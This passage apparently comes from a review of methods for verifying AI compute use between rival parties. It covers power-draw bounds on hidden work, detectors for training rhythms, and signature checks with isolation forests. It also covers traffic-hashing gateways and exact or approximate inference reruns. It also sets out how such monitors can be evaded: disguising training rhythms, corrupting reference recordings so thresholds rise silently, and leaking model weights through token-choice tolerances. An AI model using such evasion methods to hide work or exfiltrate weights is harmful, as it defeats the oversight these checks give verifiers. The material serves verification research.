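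The ceiling on hidden work is therefore 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The true maximum may be lower, because nobody has shown that one chip can reach all these extremes at once. In a direct test, though, a cheating run hid work equal to 41% of capacity while using about the same energy as an honest run. A verifier with only a power meter and a confirmed number format can't rule out large amounts of hidden work.

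### Why rerunning the declared work helps

The largest source of uncertainty is how much energy the declared work uses per operation. The verifier can measure this by rerunning the work with the same data on its own hardware. It then has to allow only for the difference between its hardware and the operator's, instead of a range of 1.09 picojoules per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules, because energy use varied by 2–3% between A100 cards. The smaller range lowers the ceiling from 1.16 to 0.34. In the new worst case, the declared work takes up 83% of the chip's capacity. The uncertainty about that work's energy use then amounts to only 13 watts, so most of the remaining room for undeclared work comes from the 41 watts of overhead.

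But the comparison works only if the verifier knows the clock speed the operator used. A chip's voltage changes with its clock speed, and energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. The paper estimates that this could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, which would raise the ceiling back to about 1. An antenna beside the rack might be able to detect the clock speed, but no method is ready for use.

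The verifier can make two further assumptions that lower the ceiling much more. The first is that each operation does useful work. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, whereas blocks of a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy is enough for only about a fifth as many operations. The second is that a chip working throughout never has the low overhead of a cold one.

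The table's last column applies each ceiling to 16,000 A100s over 54 days. This is only an illustration, because the measurements come from single cards and the paper leaves the calculation for a whole facility as an open problem.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Ceiling on hidden work, relative to capacity | Hidden operations, 16,000 A100s for 54 days |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
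| Energy cost from a rerun at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Hidden work costs as much as the tested model blocks | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| The chip never has the overhead of a cold one | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

The last two rows depend on what the operator is hiding, which the verifier can't check. If the verifier assumes only that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format, as training a large model probably would, the ceilings in the first two rows fall to 0.66 and 0.23.

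### One meter for a whole datacentre

Fitting every GPU with a probe would take a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter on a facility's power supply could detect a large training run.

The size of the load does little to identify the workload. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which doesn't distinguish them from other large users of electricity, and concludes that such a facility has no distinctive power signature from outside. But the power draw of a large training run rises and falls in a regular cycle, often about a second long, because the GPUs all compute at once and then draw less power while they exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters can shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat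 for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts. Chatbot requests arrive at irregular times, so inference should not produce such a regular cycle.

No facility recordings were available, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated them. They took the training part from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which bases its model on published measurements. They devised the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real measurements.

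The rhythm drifts as GPUs overheat or network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon fails. Its detection rate fell from 98% with no drift to 23% with moderate drift. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues propose instead follows the rhythm as it changes, a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers also use. It works as follows:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
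2. For each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Find the path through the frames that follows the strongest fluctuations, with a penalty for every change of frequency.
4. Raise an alarm if the average score along the path exceeds a threshold.

The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even with heavy drift, when its threshold was set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, the high and low parts of a one-second cycle largely cancel out.

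Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. The detector still caught at least 95% of windows at 43 of them. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid most windows. It didn't slow the GPUs down, but it made the model learn less from the same data. In tests with a small model of 30 million parameters, one version hid 55% of windows and needed 267% more computing to reach the same result. Another hid 73% and needed 93% more, which is equivalent to losing 48% of training speed. That loss is similar to the one from Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises. Nobody has measured how much extra computing a large model would need.

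A verifier can also watch for longer than five minutes. A false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive windows and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for the whole period. Against the disguise that hid 73% of windows, this method caught 44% of simulated runs within an hour and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the other 13%, the evidence did not build up, so watching for longer would not have helped.

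Real facilities may be harder to monitor than the simulated ones. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites H100 jobs whose power swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. The detector searches only for cycles of up to about three seconds, although a verifier could extend the range with longer frames. The simulations also didn't include a training run that used, say, a tenth of a facility's chips while the rest served a chatbot.

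Workloads other than training can produce a similar rhythm in power draw. In a separate test with more elaborate classifiers, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model, including inference requests sent at regular intervals and a GPU's own power controller. The classifiers labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. A compliant operator who runs large batches of inference could therefore face repeated alarms, and the verifier would need other evidence to clear the operator.

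The rhythm may also disappear for innocent reasons. Sudden swings in power can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so Oracle smooths them, and *EasyRider* proposes hardware for the same purpose. A large enough energy store could charge while the GPUs exchange results and discharge while they compute, leaving the facility's total load flat. The verifier could then measure power between the store and the GPUs, or at the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store is inside the racks, the meters have to be there too.

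## Comparing power draw with recordings of the declared work

Most of the detectors described so far look for signs of training, so the verifier must know in advance what training looks like, including disguised training. These detectors can miss a new disguise, and they can raise false alarms on honest work that resembles training. Kimpson tested the opposite approach on a single GPU. The verifier records the current the GPU draws during the declared work, and later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, whatever the reason.

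### "Is this declared work?" instead of "is this training?"

The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart, who call such a recording a signature. They doubted that a classifier trained on one country's chips would work on another's, where the chips, software and models may all be different and the operator can run any code it likes. If training normally uses 40% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and inference uses 20%, an operator could match the inference figure by training at half speed, a slowdown that a state could probably accept. Checking against a signature is much more restrictive, because the hidden work has to look like one particular declared workload, such as an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B answering prompts on 128 H100s, rather than just unlike training.

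Inspectors need temporary access to the operator's code to confirm what the GPU is doing while they record it. After that, they need only the power meter until the operator introduces a new type of workload. Scher and Thiergart expect the power signature to depend very little on what the prompts are about, so the operator could make the recording with questions about sport and keep its later work on cybersecurity private. Baker and colleagues propose a variant in which the verifier makes the recordings on its own hardware, but these would also have to match the operator's chips.

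A signature check tests whether power draw matches the declared work, while a training classifier tests only whether the workload is training. If an operator declares a chatbot but runs a physics simulation, only the signature check should raise an alarm. In Kimpson's tests, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and a classifier was never in alarm. The signature check also flagged every window of a run that performed every step of training but discarded each update, so that the model never changed.

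An alarm therefore means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Inspectors would have to find out whether the operator has an innocent explanation. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, because hidden training, undisguised training and non-AI work all scored in the same narrow range.

### From recordings to alarms

Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil, the type of probe Gargiulo and Kulp used, around a power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and took about 200,000 readings a second. The recordings cover 62 runs and 23.4 hours. All the AI runs used a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode (writing replies), prefill (reading prompts) and idling. The hidden training used five disguises, including alternating with inference and running alongside it.

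The check works as follows:

1. Record the GPU while it does only declared work. Kimpson could rely on honest runs, but a real verifier would have to supervise them.
2. Cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculate 25 features for each. The features describe how quickly and how regularly the current fluctuates, and none depends on its absolute size.
3. Fit an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data, to 680 windows of decode, prefill and idling.
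4. Set a threshold using separate recordings from another day, which contain 340 windows of decode and idling. The threshold is the score that 5% of these windows exceed.
5. Score a new five-second window every second. Start an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and end it after five in a row do not.

An isolation forest consists of many decision trees, 500 in this case. Each tree picks a feature at random and then a random cut-off between that feature's lowest and highest values, which splits the windows into two groups. It splits each group again in the same way, and continues until the windows stand alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. A window in the middle of a dense cluster takes many cuts to separate from its neighbours, while an unusual window takes only a few. The score is

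s = 2^(−d/c)

where d is the average number of cuts that the window needs and c is the number to expect for randomly arranged data, about 10 with the software's default settings. A window that needs c cuts scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the number of cuts falls. Kimpson's threshold was 0.629, so the monitor flagged any window that needed fewer than about seven cuts.

Unlike the random forests in the earlier studies, an isolation forest needs only recordings of the declared work, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training.

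### Results with complete recordings

The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows for every kind of disguise, and 100% when training ran beside inference. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

That day also included 192 short episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, between stretches of declared inference. The recordings cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 cases in which an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted those 47 as detected because the monitor flagged few of the gaps between episodes. Training alternated with inference in every episode, so nobody has yet tested the continuous monitor on training that starts and stops alongside inference.

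The results held when Kimpson varied the share of threshold windows allowed above the threshold from 1% to 10%, and the alarm rule from two windows in three to five in five. The monitor still detected all 188 episodes, with at most two false alarms during decode and four during idling.

With the original settings, there was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It occurred during the 8.35 hours when the GPU was idle. The GPU ran declared inference for only 0.475 hours, all of it decode, with no false alarms. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of F per hour, the chance of seeing none in 0.475 hours is e^(−0.475F), which falls to 5% when F is 6.3. The result is therefore compatible with about 150 false alarms a day on a single busy GPU. At the idle rate of one per 8.35 hours, 16,000 GPUs would produce about 46,000 false alarms a day, although a single alarm is far too little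 evidence for a reliable estimate.

For comparison, Kimpson trained a classifier on the same GPU with examples of ordinary and disguised training, always leaving out the disguise under test. The classifier did nearly as well. It flagged all the training that ran alongside inference, but only 76% of windows in its worst run with a different disguise. It also raised three false alarms in the 0.475 hours of decode.

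Classifiers trained without recordings of the declared work were much less reliable. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from their published recordings. The version trained on disguised examples detected all three runs that had training alongside inference, but it labelled every window of declared prefill as training. The version trained without disguised examples mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill windows but missed one of the three runs completely. The comparison is imperfect because the rebuilt classifier was 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, below the 97% they had reported. Still, a verifier with only their recordings could not have predicted which error to expect.

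### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends on accurate reference recordings. An operator who plans to cheat has a strong reason to tamper with them, and honest inspectors can also spoil them by forgetting to record a declared workload. Kimpson therefore changed the recordings on purpose and sorted the resulting failures into loud and silent ones. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work.

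The table compares the complete recordings with two incomplete sets. The fourth column covers training that ran beside inference.

| Forest fitted to | Threshold set on | Threshold | Hidden training flagged | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | 100% | One in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
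| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | 0% | None | Silent |

In the loud case, the inspectors recorded only decode. Their recordings included no idle GPU, so the forest classified idling as abnormal and the alarm sounded almost constantly. This makes the monitor useless, but inspectors would easily notice the problem.

The silent case is much more dangerous because the verifier can't tell the failed monitor from a working one. The inspectors recorded more in this case, but they included idling only when they set the threshold, not when they fitted the forest. The idle windows therefore had high scores. Since only 5% of the windows used to set the threshold may exceed it, the threshold rose above the scores of all the hidden training, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

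The raised threshold also hid the mistake of leaving prefill out of both sets of recordings. When the threshold set contained only decode, the monitor flagged every prefill window. After idling raised the threshold, the monitor flagged none. The verifier can therefore rely on alarms to reveal a missing workload only if nothing else has raised the threshold.

### How little training it takes to corrupt the recordings

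An operator can cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the verifier records. The threshold recordings are especially vulnerable. Suppose they contain n windows of declared work and the operator adds k windows of training, which nearly always have higher scores. The threshold is the score that a fraction α of all the windows exceed. Training fills that top fraction by itself once

k / (n + k) ≥ α, or k ≥ αn / (1 − α)

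With 340 declared windows and α at 5%, k must be at least 17.9, so 18 windows are enough. That is 90 seconds of training in a half-hour recording. With 18 or more, the declared work no longer keeps the threshold low. When Kimpson added 18 windows of ordinary training, detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell from 100% to zero. The formula gives 4 windows for an α of 1% and 38 for an α of 10%, which also matches the experiment.

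A verifier who lowers α to avoid false alarms makes the recordings easier to corrupt. A longer recording doesn't help much, because the operator still needs to corrupt only the same share of it, about three minutes per hour. The same arithmetic should apply to the facility-level detector that Kimpson and colleagues propose, since its threshold also comes from declared work and allows only 1% false alarms.

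Training can also contaminate the recordings used to fit the forest, which then treats it as normal. Adding 50 windows of training, or about four minutes, hid ordinary training of the whole model, but the monitor still flagged all training of small added matrices. The hidden run that most resembled declared work was harder to conceal this way. The monitor still flagged 35% of its windows after Kimpson added 500 windows of training, and flagged none only after 1,000, when training made up 60% of the windows used to fit the forest. The contamination caused no additional alarms on declared work.

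### Testing the monitor with known training

A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken, so the verifier has to test it. In a positive control, the verifier runs a known training job on the GPU and checks whether the monitor raises an alarm. With the complete recordings, the monitor flagged every window of ordinary training. The silent monitor in the table flagged 0.17% of them, so a single short test would have shown that it was broken.

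However, a monitor can pass an easy control, such as detecting ordinary training, and still miss a hidden run. After the 18 windows of training had corrupted the threshold, the monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of ordinary training but missed every window of the hidden run. The contamination had raised the threshold only to the bottom of the range for ordinary training, so most ordinary training was still above it. The hidden run was now below it because its power draw looks more like that of declared work.

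A control therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the verifier fears hidden training might. This reduces the method's main advantage, which is that the verifier can fit the monitor without examples of disguised training. Kimpson concludes that the verifier still needs such examples to test the monitor. Passing the test is evidence only about disguises similar to the one tested.

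On a cluster where the rules forbid training, the control does not have to produce a trained model. The verifier could use a run that discards its updates, because the check flagged those runs too.

### The same problem in warhead verification

Kimpson compares the reference recordings to the templates used in nuclear warhead verification. Nuclear inspectors want to confirm that an object due for dismantlement is a real warhead, but its owner won't let them learn how it is built. Yan and Glaser describe two ways to do this in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. In the attribute approach, inspectors check for properties that warheads should have, such as containing more than 2 kg of plutonium. In the template approach, they compare the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead they believe is genuine.

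A training classifier is closer to the attribute approach, because it looks for properties that training should have. It also shares a weakness of that approach. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) points out that a fake can pass every attribute test if the list of attributes is incomplete. The signature check corresponds to the template approach, which Yan and Glaser say is generally considered more robust against cheating.

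A template can work with little information. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best-known American system identifies warhead items from 16 numbers that summarise their gamma radiation. The most fundamental challenge of the approach, according to Yan and Glaser, is establishing that the reference warhead is genuine.

The usual proposal is for inspectors to arrive unannounced at a missile site and pick a random warhead from a deployed missile, because a country that depends on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) adds that inspectors could take warheads from several missiles and compare them with one another. Vavrek and colleagues still regard authenticity as an open question, because a complete answer would require classified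 knowledge of the chain of custody for the country's warheads.

A deployed missile chosen without warning can supply a reference warhead, because such missiles normally carry real ones. AI verification has no good equivalent. If an operator is already training in secret, a surprise recording could capture the training along with the declared work, and comparing recordings from different days would expose the training only if it varied between them. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and make sure that the operator can't train during them. This may be difficult. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors could struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that runs. A classifier trained elsewhere might help to screen the recordings, but the more robust version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier would have rejected all of Kimpson's honest prefill.

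Secrecy is a concern in both fields. A warhead's radiation can reveal its design, so Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a measuring circuit from about 500 simple components that inspectors can check individually. The circuit displays only the number of neutrons detected in agreed time windows. Similarly, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites research in which observers worked out a model's architecture from the GPU's magnetic field. An operator might therefore insist on a device that withholds the raw current readings and reports only alarms, but the verifier would then have to trust that device as well as the probe.

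### Drift between days and the thin margin

A GPU's current might change from one week to the next, whereas a warhead's radiation hardly does. Decode was stable in Kimpson's tests. Over five runs on four days, the check flagged only the first window of each run, or 5 of 850 windows in total. Idling was less consistent. The check flagged 9% of idle windows on the day the threshold recordings were made, but 0.1% the day before.

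A rougher experiment by Kimpson suggests that a verifier should spread its recordings over several days. Kimpson built each reference from about four minutes of one decode run. On average, the references flagged 11% of the remaining windows from the same run and 29% of decode windows from other days. These figures aren't comparable with the main results, because the references were much shorter and used a different threshold rule.

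Small shifts matter because declared and hidden work have similar scores. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlap only at the first window of each decode run. The lowest score for training that ran beside inference was 0.658, compared with a threshold of 0.629. These scores correspond to averages of about 6.2 and 6.9 cuts in the isolation forest, a difference of less than one cut.

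The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on one short recording of decode and one of idling. When Kimpson resampled them, the threshold varied between 0.545 and 0.641, which at worst leaves a gap of 0.017. Idling largely determines the threshold and is also the workload that the equipment measured least well. The digitiser had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for it to follow, so they appear in the data as slower fluctuations that did not occur. For an idle GPU, which draws little current, these false fluctuations could have up to 13 times the variance of the real ones.

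### One small model on one GPU

The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 is about 2,400 times the size of Kimpson's model, and training or serving a model that large takes many GPUs. No one has tested the check on a model that runs across several GPUs, or with one probe for a group of them. The probe also did not measure the current that the GPU draws through its PCIe slot.

The declaration was also unusually simple, covering one model and three states. A commercial operator might serve dozens of models under loads that change by the hour. The verifier would have to record each declared workload, and record it again after any major software change. Each added workload also widens the range of behaviour the forest accepts as normal, which may leave more room for hidden work. Kimpson did not measure how the detection rate or the effort of recording changes as the declaration grows.

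The most important missing test is probably one against an operator who adapts. None of the five disguises was designed to defeat this detector, and they did not include the one that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, which mixes inference with the training of small added matrices. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that can write any code to imitate a signature. The margin is so thin that a fairly small improvement in a disguise might defeat the detector.

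Even a perfect match leaves some things unverified. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might compress a workload into fewer chip-hours without changing its physical signature, which would make it harder to account for the cluster's time. Kimpson used the same model architecture throughout, so the results don't show whether the check would detect a different model substituted for the declared one. If the two models had the same architecture, the current would probably look much the same, and the verifier would have to examine the models' replies.

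## Recording cluster traffic and rerunning declared inference

To check a model's replies, a verifier could ask the operator to save every prompt and reply, then rerun some of the prompts on the declared model. But the operator could leave an undeclared model's replies out of the record.

Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing all of a data centre's incoming and outgoing traffic to close this gap. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to show that declared work accounts for the hashed data. This sample is much more useful than a sample of declared chats, because the hashes also cover replies that the operator did not declare.

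### Hashing the traffic

The Secure Gateway Device computes the hashes. It goes on the frontend network, at a point where the data centre has already decrypted incoming requests. Traffic between GPUs on the backend network doesn't pass through it.

A hash fixes the content of a message, but an operator could also hide information in the packets that carry it, for instance in the port number or the exact sending time. The device therefore overwrites every free field in the packet headers with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send messages, so the two parties generate them together. Each party commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them.

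The operator will also worry that the verifier's hashing processor sends out more than hashes. The hashes leave through an optical fibre with a passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass strands fused together. The splitter gives the operator an identical copy to compare with its own calculation. The operator's equipment then retransmits the hashes at its own pace, to remove any message hidden in their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor confirm that the hashes are unchanged, so neither party has to trust the other's chips.

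For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 40 GB of outgoing traffic a second. Most of this is formatting, because a chatbot service may wrap every token in about 200 bytes. They estimate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash all the traffic with about 13% of its logic. The operator has to store the original data, up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

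The verifier could misuse hashes of very short messages to recover their contents. A packet that contains one token in a fixed format has only about 200,000 possible contents, so the verifier could hash them all and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least 10 tokens at a time or computing one hash for every 100 packets or so.

Nobody has built the device. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, some 8,000 times too slow for the cluster above. Hardware should be much faster, since researchers have built packet-scrubbing equipment that runs at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange monitors its trades with dozens of commercial network taps. The combination is untested, especially the cross-checks between two parties who distrust each other.

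### One request from server to audit

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes such taps part of a complete verification system for rival states. A single chat request would go through it as follows:

1. The request enters a group of servers through a tapped cable, and the reply leaves the same way. The cable also carries file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' chats, and the tap makes no distinction between them.
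2. The tap hashes groups of packets and sends out the hashes. Both parties note when each hash arrives.
3. The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each chat or file.
4. At some later date, the verifier selects hashes at random.
5. The operator sends the matching data, the manifest entries and the details needed for a rerun to a sealed audit environment.
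6. Computers in the audit environment hash the data again, reassemble the chat, rerun it on the declared model and check whether it complied with the rules.
7. If the computers agree, both parties receive the result. For a compliant chat, this can be just the hashes that the verifier selected.

An operator who can't produce matching data fails the audit outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different reply, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so somebody has to investigate. Cankaya treats the rules for the investigation as partly political and does not settle them.

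The scheme also assumes that the declared software and recorded inputs can account for nearly everything that leaves the servers. This is plausible for chat replies but much less so for maintenance sessions or GPU temperature reports, whose contents nobody can recompute. Cankaya lists this as an unsolved problem. Cankaya and colleagues would limit such data by rule and use the recorded traffic to check that the operator stays within the limit.

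### Where the rerun takes place

A rerun needs the model's weights and a customer's chat, and the operator won't want to send either to a rival state, even encrypted. Cankaya puts the audit environment inside the operator's own data centre and cuts it off from every other network. It contains at least three small clusters with hardware from different suppliers. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. All the clusters receive the same data, and nothing leaves the environment unless their results agree. The verifier's machines can therefore work on the weights without being able to send them to the verifier, and the operator's machines can't approve a false declaration by themselves.

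The verifier may not trust the commercial GPUs it needs for the rerun. Cankaya would give those GPUs the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so that a compromised GPU can't fake a match. A much simpler computer, which the verifier does trust, would hold the claimed result and compare it with the GPUs' output.

A malicious machine can still leak a little information by deliberately returning a wrong answer to block a result. Each blocked result can convey one bit to the verifier, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The audit environment could be as small as three racks, far easier to guard than a whole data centre, but every monitored site would need one. A few shared facilities would be easier to protect, but secret data would have to leave the operator's premises.

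Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for an audit environment, but they are still very slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they would have to simulate a GPU's rounding to reproduce it, and nobody has yet done that inside such a proof.

### Why a rerun gives different numbers

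A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, each 4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A GPU divides long sums among many arithmetic units, and the kernel determines the order in which the GPU combines their results. The software chooses kernels partly by matrix size, which depends on the batch of requests the server processes together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. Different generations of GPU also group the additions differently in hardware.

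These differences matter when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. The rerun may pick the other one, and the rest of the reply then diverges because each token depends on those before it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it was set to always pick the most likely token.

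The verifier can prevent this divergence by feeding the recorded reply back into the model and checking each token against the one the model would generate at that position. The GPU can process the entire reply at once, as it does with a prompt, so the check is often three to five times as fast as generating the reply. The recomputed scores still differ slightly from the originals, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept.

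### What a tolerance lets through

Any tolerance gives the operator some choice over the replies. If two tokens are close enough that the verifier would accept either, the operator can send one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity of this channel from the results of *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Even if the verifier knows the random seed behind each reply, each token can still carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. A cluster of 200,000 fully busy GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second. That is enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days, or the 14 GB of weights from the earlier fine-tuning example in about 47 minutes. This is a worst-case estimate, but the channel is by far the largest gap left in the gateway design.

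A tolerance can also hide undeclared computation. Adding an undeclared request to a batch of replies takes little extra time, because the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity. The larger batch may change the rounding of the declared replies, but a tolerant verifier has to ignore changes of that size. An operator might also run faster arithmetic than it declared and use the saved time for something else.

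*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* measured which changes a verifier could detect when rerunning work on a different generation of GPU. Changing the format of the compressed weights produced differences 21 to 27 times as large as those caused by the change of hardware. Using different software for the attention layers produced differences 5 to 10 times as large as the hardware change did. Changing the batch size or the number of GPUs that shared the model had no distinguishable effect. A verifier with the wrong hardware and no way to imitate the right hardware therefore can't use the replies to check the declared batch size.

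### Exact reruns

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which appears in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the verifier can do without a tolerance. For software without atomic additions, the operator has to record:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format used to serve them
- how the operator divided the model among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for writing replies
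- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every step

Only the batch size changes over time, and recording it takes one number per step. Servers that process some prompts while generating replies to others also have to record the phase and length of each request in the batch.

The experiments used two common inference engines, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifications or special settings. They covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, some with inputs of about 120,000 tokens. With all five conditions fixed, repeated runs matched exactly, except for some models with compressed integer weights. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* traces these exceptions to kernels that use atomic additions. Choosing another kernel solved the problem for one of these models, Qwen 3 8B. Results matched between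 different cards of the same type and between the H100 and H200, but not between the A100 and H100. The vLLM tests compared only token probabilities, because that engine doesn't normally provide intermediate results.

A verifier without the right GPU can imitate one in software. An emulator that runs only on ordinary processors reproduced all 71 million intermediate values compared in one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It also reproduced the other main type of block for four GPU models. A full pass through the model matched too, but only on an A100 with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. The main failure was on an H100 with a 100-token input, where 37.9% of the values in one step differed because NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't cover. The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models.

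In these tests, the number of other requests in the batch could affect a reply, but their content never did. In some other systems, the content can matter too. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that one 8-bit format changed the results of embedding models by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs, because it adjusts its scale to the whole batch. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a mixture-of-experts model with limited capacity per expert can also route a token differently when the other tokens in the batch change. Operators of such systems would have to record entire batches.

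Some developers use kernels whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch. An early set processed about 20% fewer tokens per second, while DeepSeek reports minimal losses for its own. These kernels make reruns simpler, but they also remove the rounding differences that could reveal an undeclared request. Even with standard kernels, batch size made no difference in the tests for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so an operator could presumably add a hidden prompt to such a batch without changing any bits of the declared results.

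The computing power needed for the reruns depends on the number of samples, not on the size of the cluster. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* considers rerunning 3,200 chats a day, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. This would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone and at least 30 with emulation. If the operator misreports 0.1% of chats, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching at least one that day. If it misreports 0.01%, the chance is 27% in one day and 96% over ten days.

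Those percentages can still amount to a lot of text. If a cluster writes 200 million tokens a second, 0.1% of its output is about 17 billion tokens a day.

### Approximate checks

An operator may be unable or unwilling to record everything that an exact rerun requires, and a verifier may have no emulator for the operator's kernels. Approximate methods instead test whether the recorded and rerun results differ by more than rounding in the declared computation would cause.

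*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator save the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. Each record takes 258 bytes, about 8 per token. The verifier recomputes the values and rejects the reply if more than 38 differ in their exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size) or if the remaining digits differ too much.

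In tests with three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, honest runs on different GPUs and attention software had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Runs with altered prompts had at least 67, and replies from a different model had at least 125. The method therefore made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing some of the same measurements, so the result doesn't give a reliable error rate for new models or hardware.

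*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that generated text on strangers' GPUs and used TOPLOC to check them. Auditing a batch can be up to 100 times as fast as generating it.

Karvonen and colleagues propose two other methods. The only extra data Token-DiFR needs is the random seed. A typical inference engine adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier adds the same random numbers, and over 98% of the tokens match. When a token doesn't match, Token-DiFR calculates how far the operator's token scored below the verifier's choice, and it averages these gaps over many tokens. Activation-DiFR works more like TOPLOC, but it compresses a layer's values into a few random combinations instead of saving the largest ones.

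The table compares what the methods detected. The "cache" holds a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and operators can save memory by storing it in an 8-bit format.

| Method | Extra data from the operator | Detected in tests | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Five details of the run | Changes that altered the rounding | Changes that leave every bit the same |
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes per token | Another model, an altered prompt, 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic | Slight fine-tuning, 8-bit arithmetic, text written by another model |
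| Token-DiFR | Random seed | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, an 8-bit cache within about 1,000–5,000 | Slight changes in sampling, if honest hardware varies |
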